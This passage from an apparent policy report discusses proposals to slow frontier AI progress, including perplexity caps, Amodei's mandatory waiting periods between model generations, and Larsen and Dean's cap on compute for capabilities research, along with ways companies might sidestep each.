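Capability score = a + b × base model's log-perplexity + c × release date

The term c captures improvement that the base model's loss doesn't explain. It came to 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov corrected for differences in how models split text, and the result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web pages instead of code.

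Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also applies to closed models. Under a cap, companies would put more people and chips into RL and inference than they did in 2025 and 2026, which would make progress faster than he estimates. But in those years they were expanding RL while it was still cheap. With the base model held fixed, RL would eventually reach the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues measured, so progress could slow by more than half in later years. Ivanov also warns that a company might raise its model's perplexity artificially. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be very capable.

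A cap on pretraining alone would probably slow development and shift effort to RL and inference. Counting RL in the total, as SB 53 does, would bring RL under the cap but leave out inference and experiments.

### Amodei's plan and limits on research

Amodei's November plan mostly avoids this problem because it limits capabilities and how companies use models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes its five parts. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access. Training or deployment would stop at capability thresholds where safety and security had not kept up. Companies would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

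The waiting period would apply whether the improvement came from pretraining or RL. A company could still continue its research with older models, and it could try to split a large improvement into smaller ones that each fell below the threshold. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), so laws such as SB 53 could continue alongside it.

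Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short and imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches dangerous levels. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

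Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. The delay limits only pretraining, so the company could have moved effort to RL. A simple switch to other capability work is less likely, though, because Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its RL, pretraining and inference teams to safety and security work, and Parekh reports that over 100 more are following.

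*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a single limit on all of a company's capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would verify the figures. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, by about a year. A percentage cap restricts research less as a company's total compute grows. If total compute tripled in a year, 15 percent of the new total would equal 45 percent of the old one, or about 70 percent of what the company in the illustration used for capabilities research before the cap.

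Such a cap covers pretraining, RL and experiments, so a company can't get around it by moving compute among them. The company could still try to relabel research as customer use or safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting doubtful uses as capabilities work, because wrongly including a harmless activity does less damage than leaving out one that speeds up progress. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure lists separately the part of customer use that the company later trains on. Otherwise, a company could easily use customer traffic to generate RL data outside the cap.
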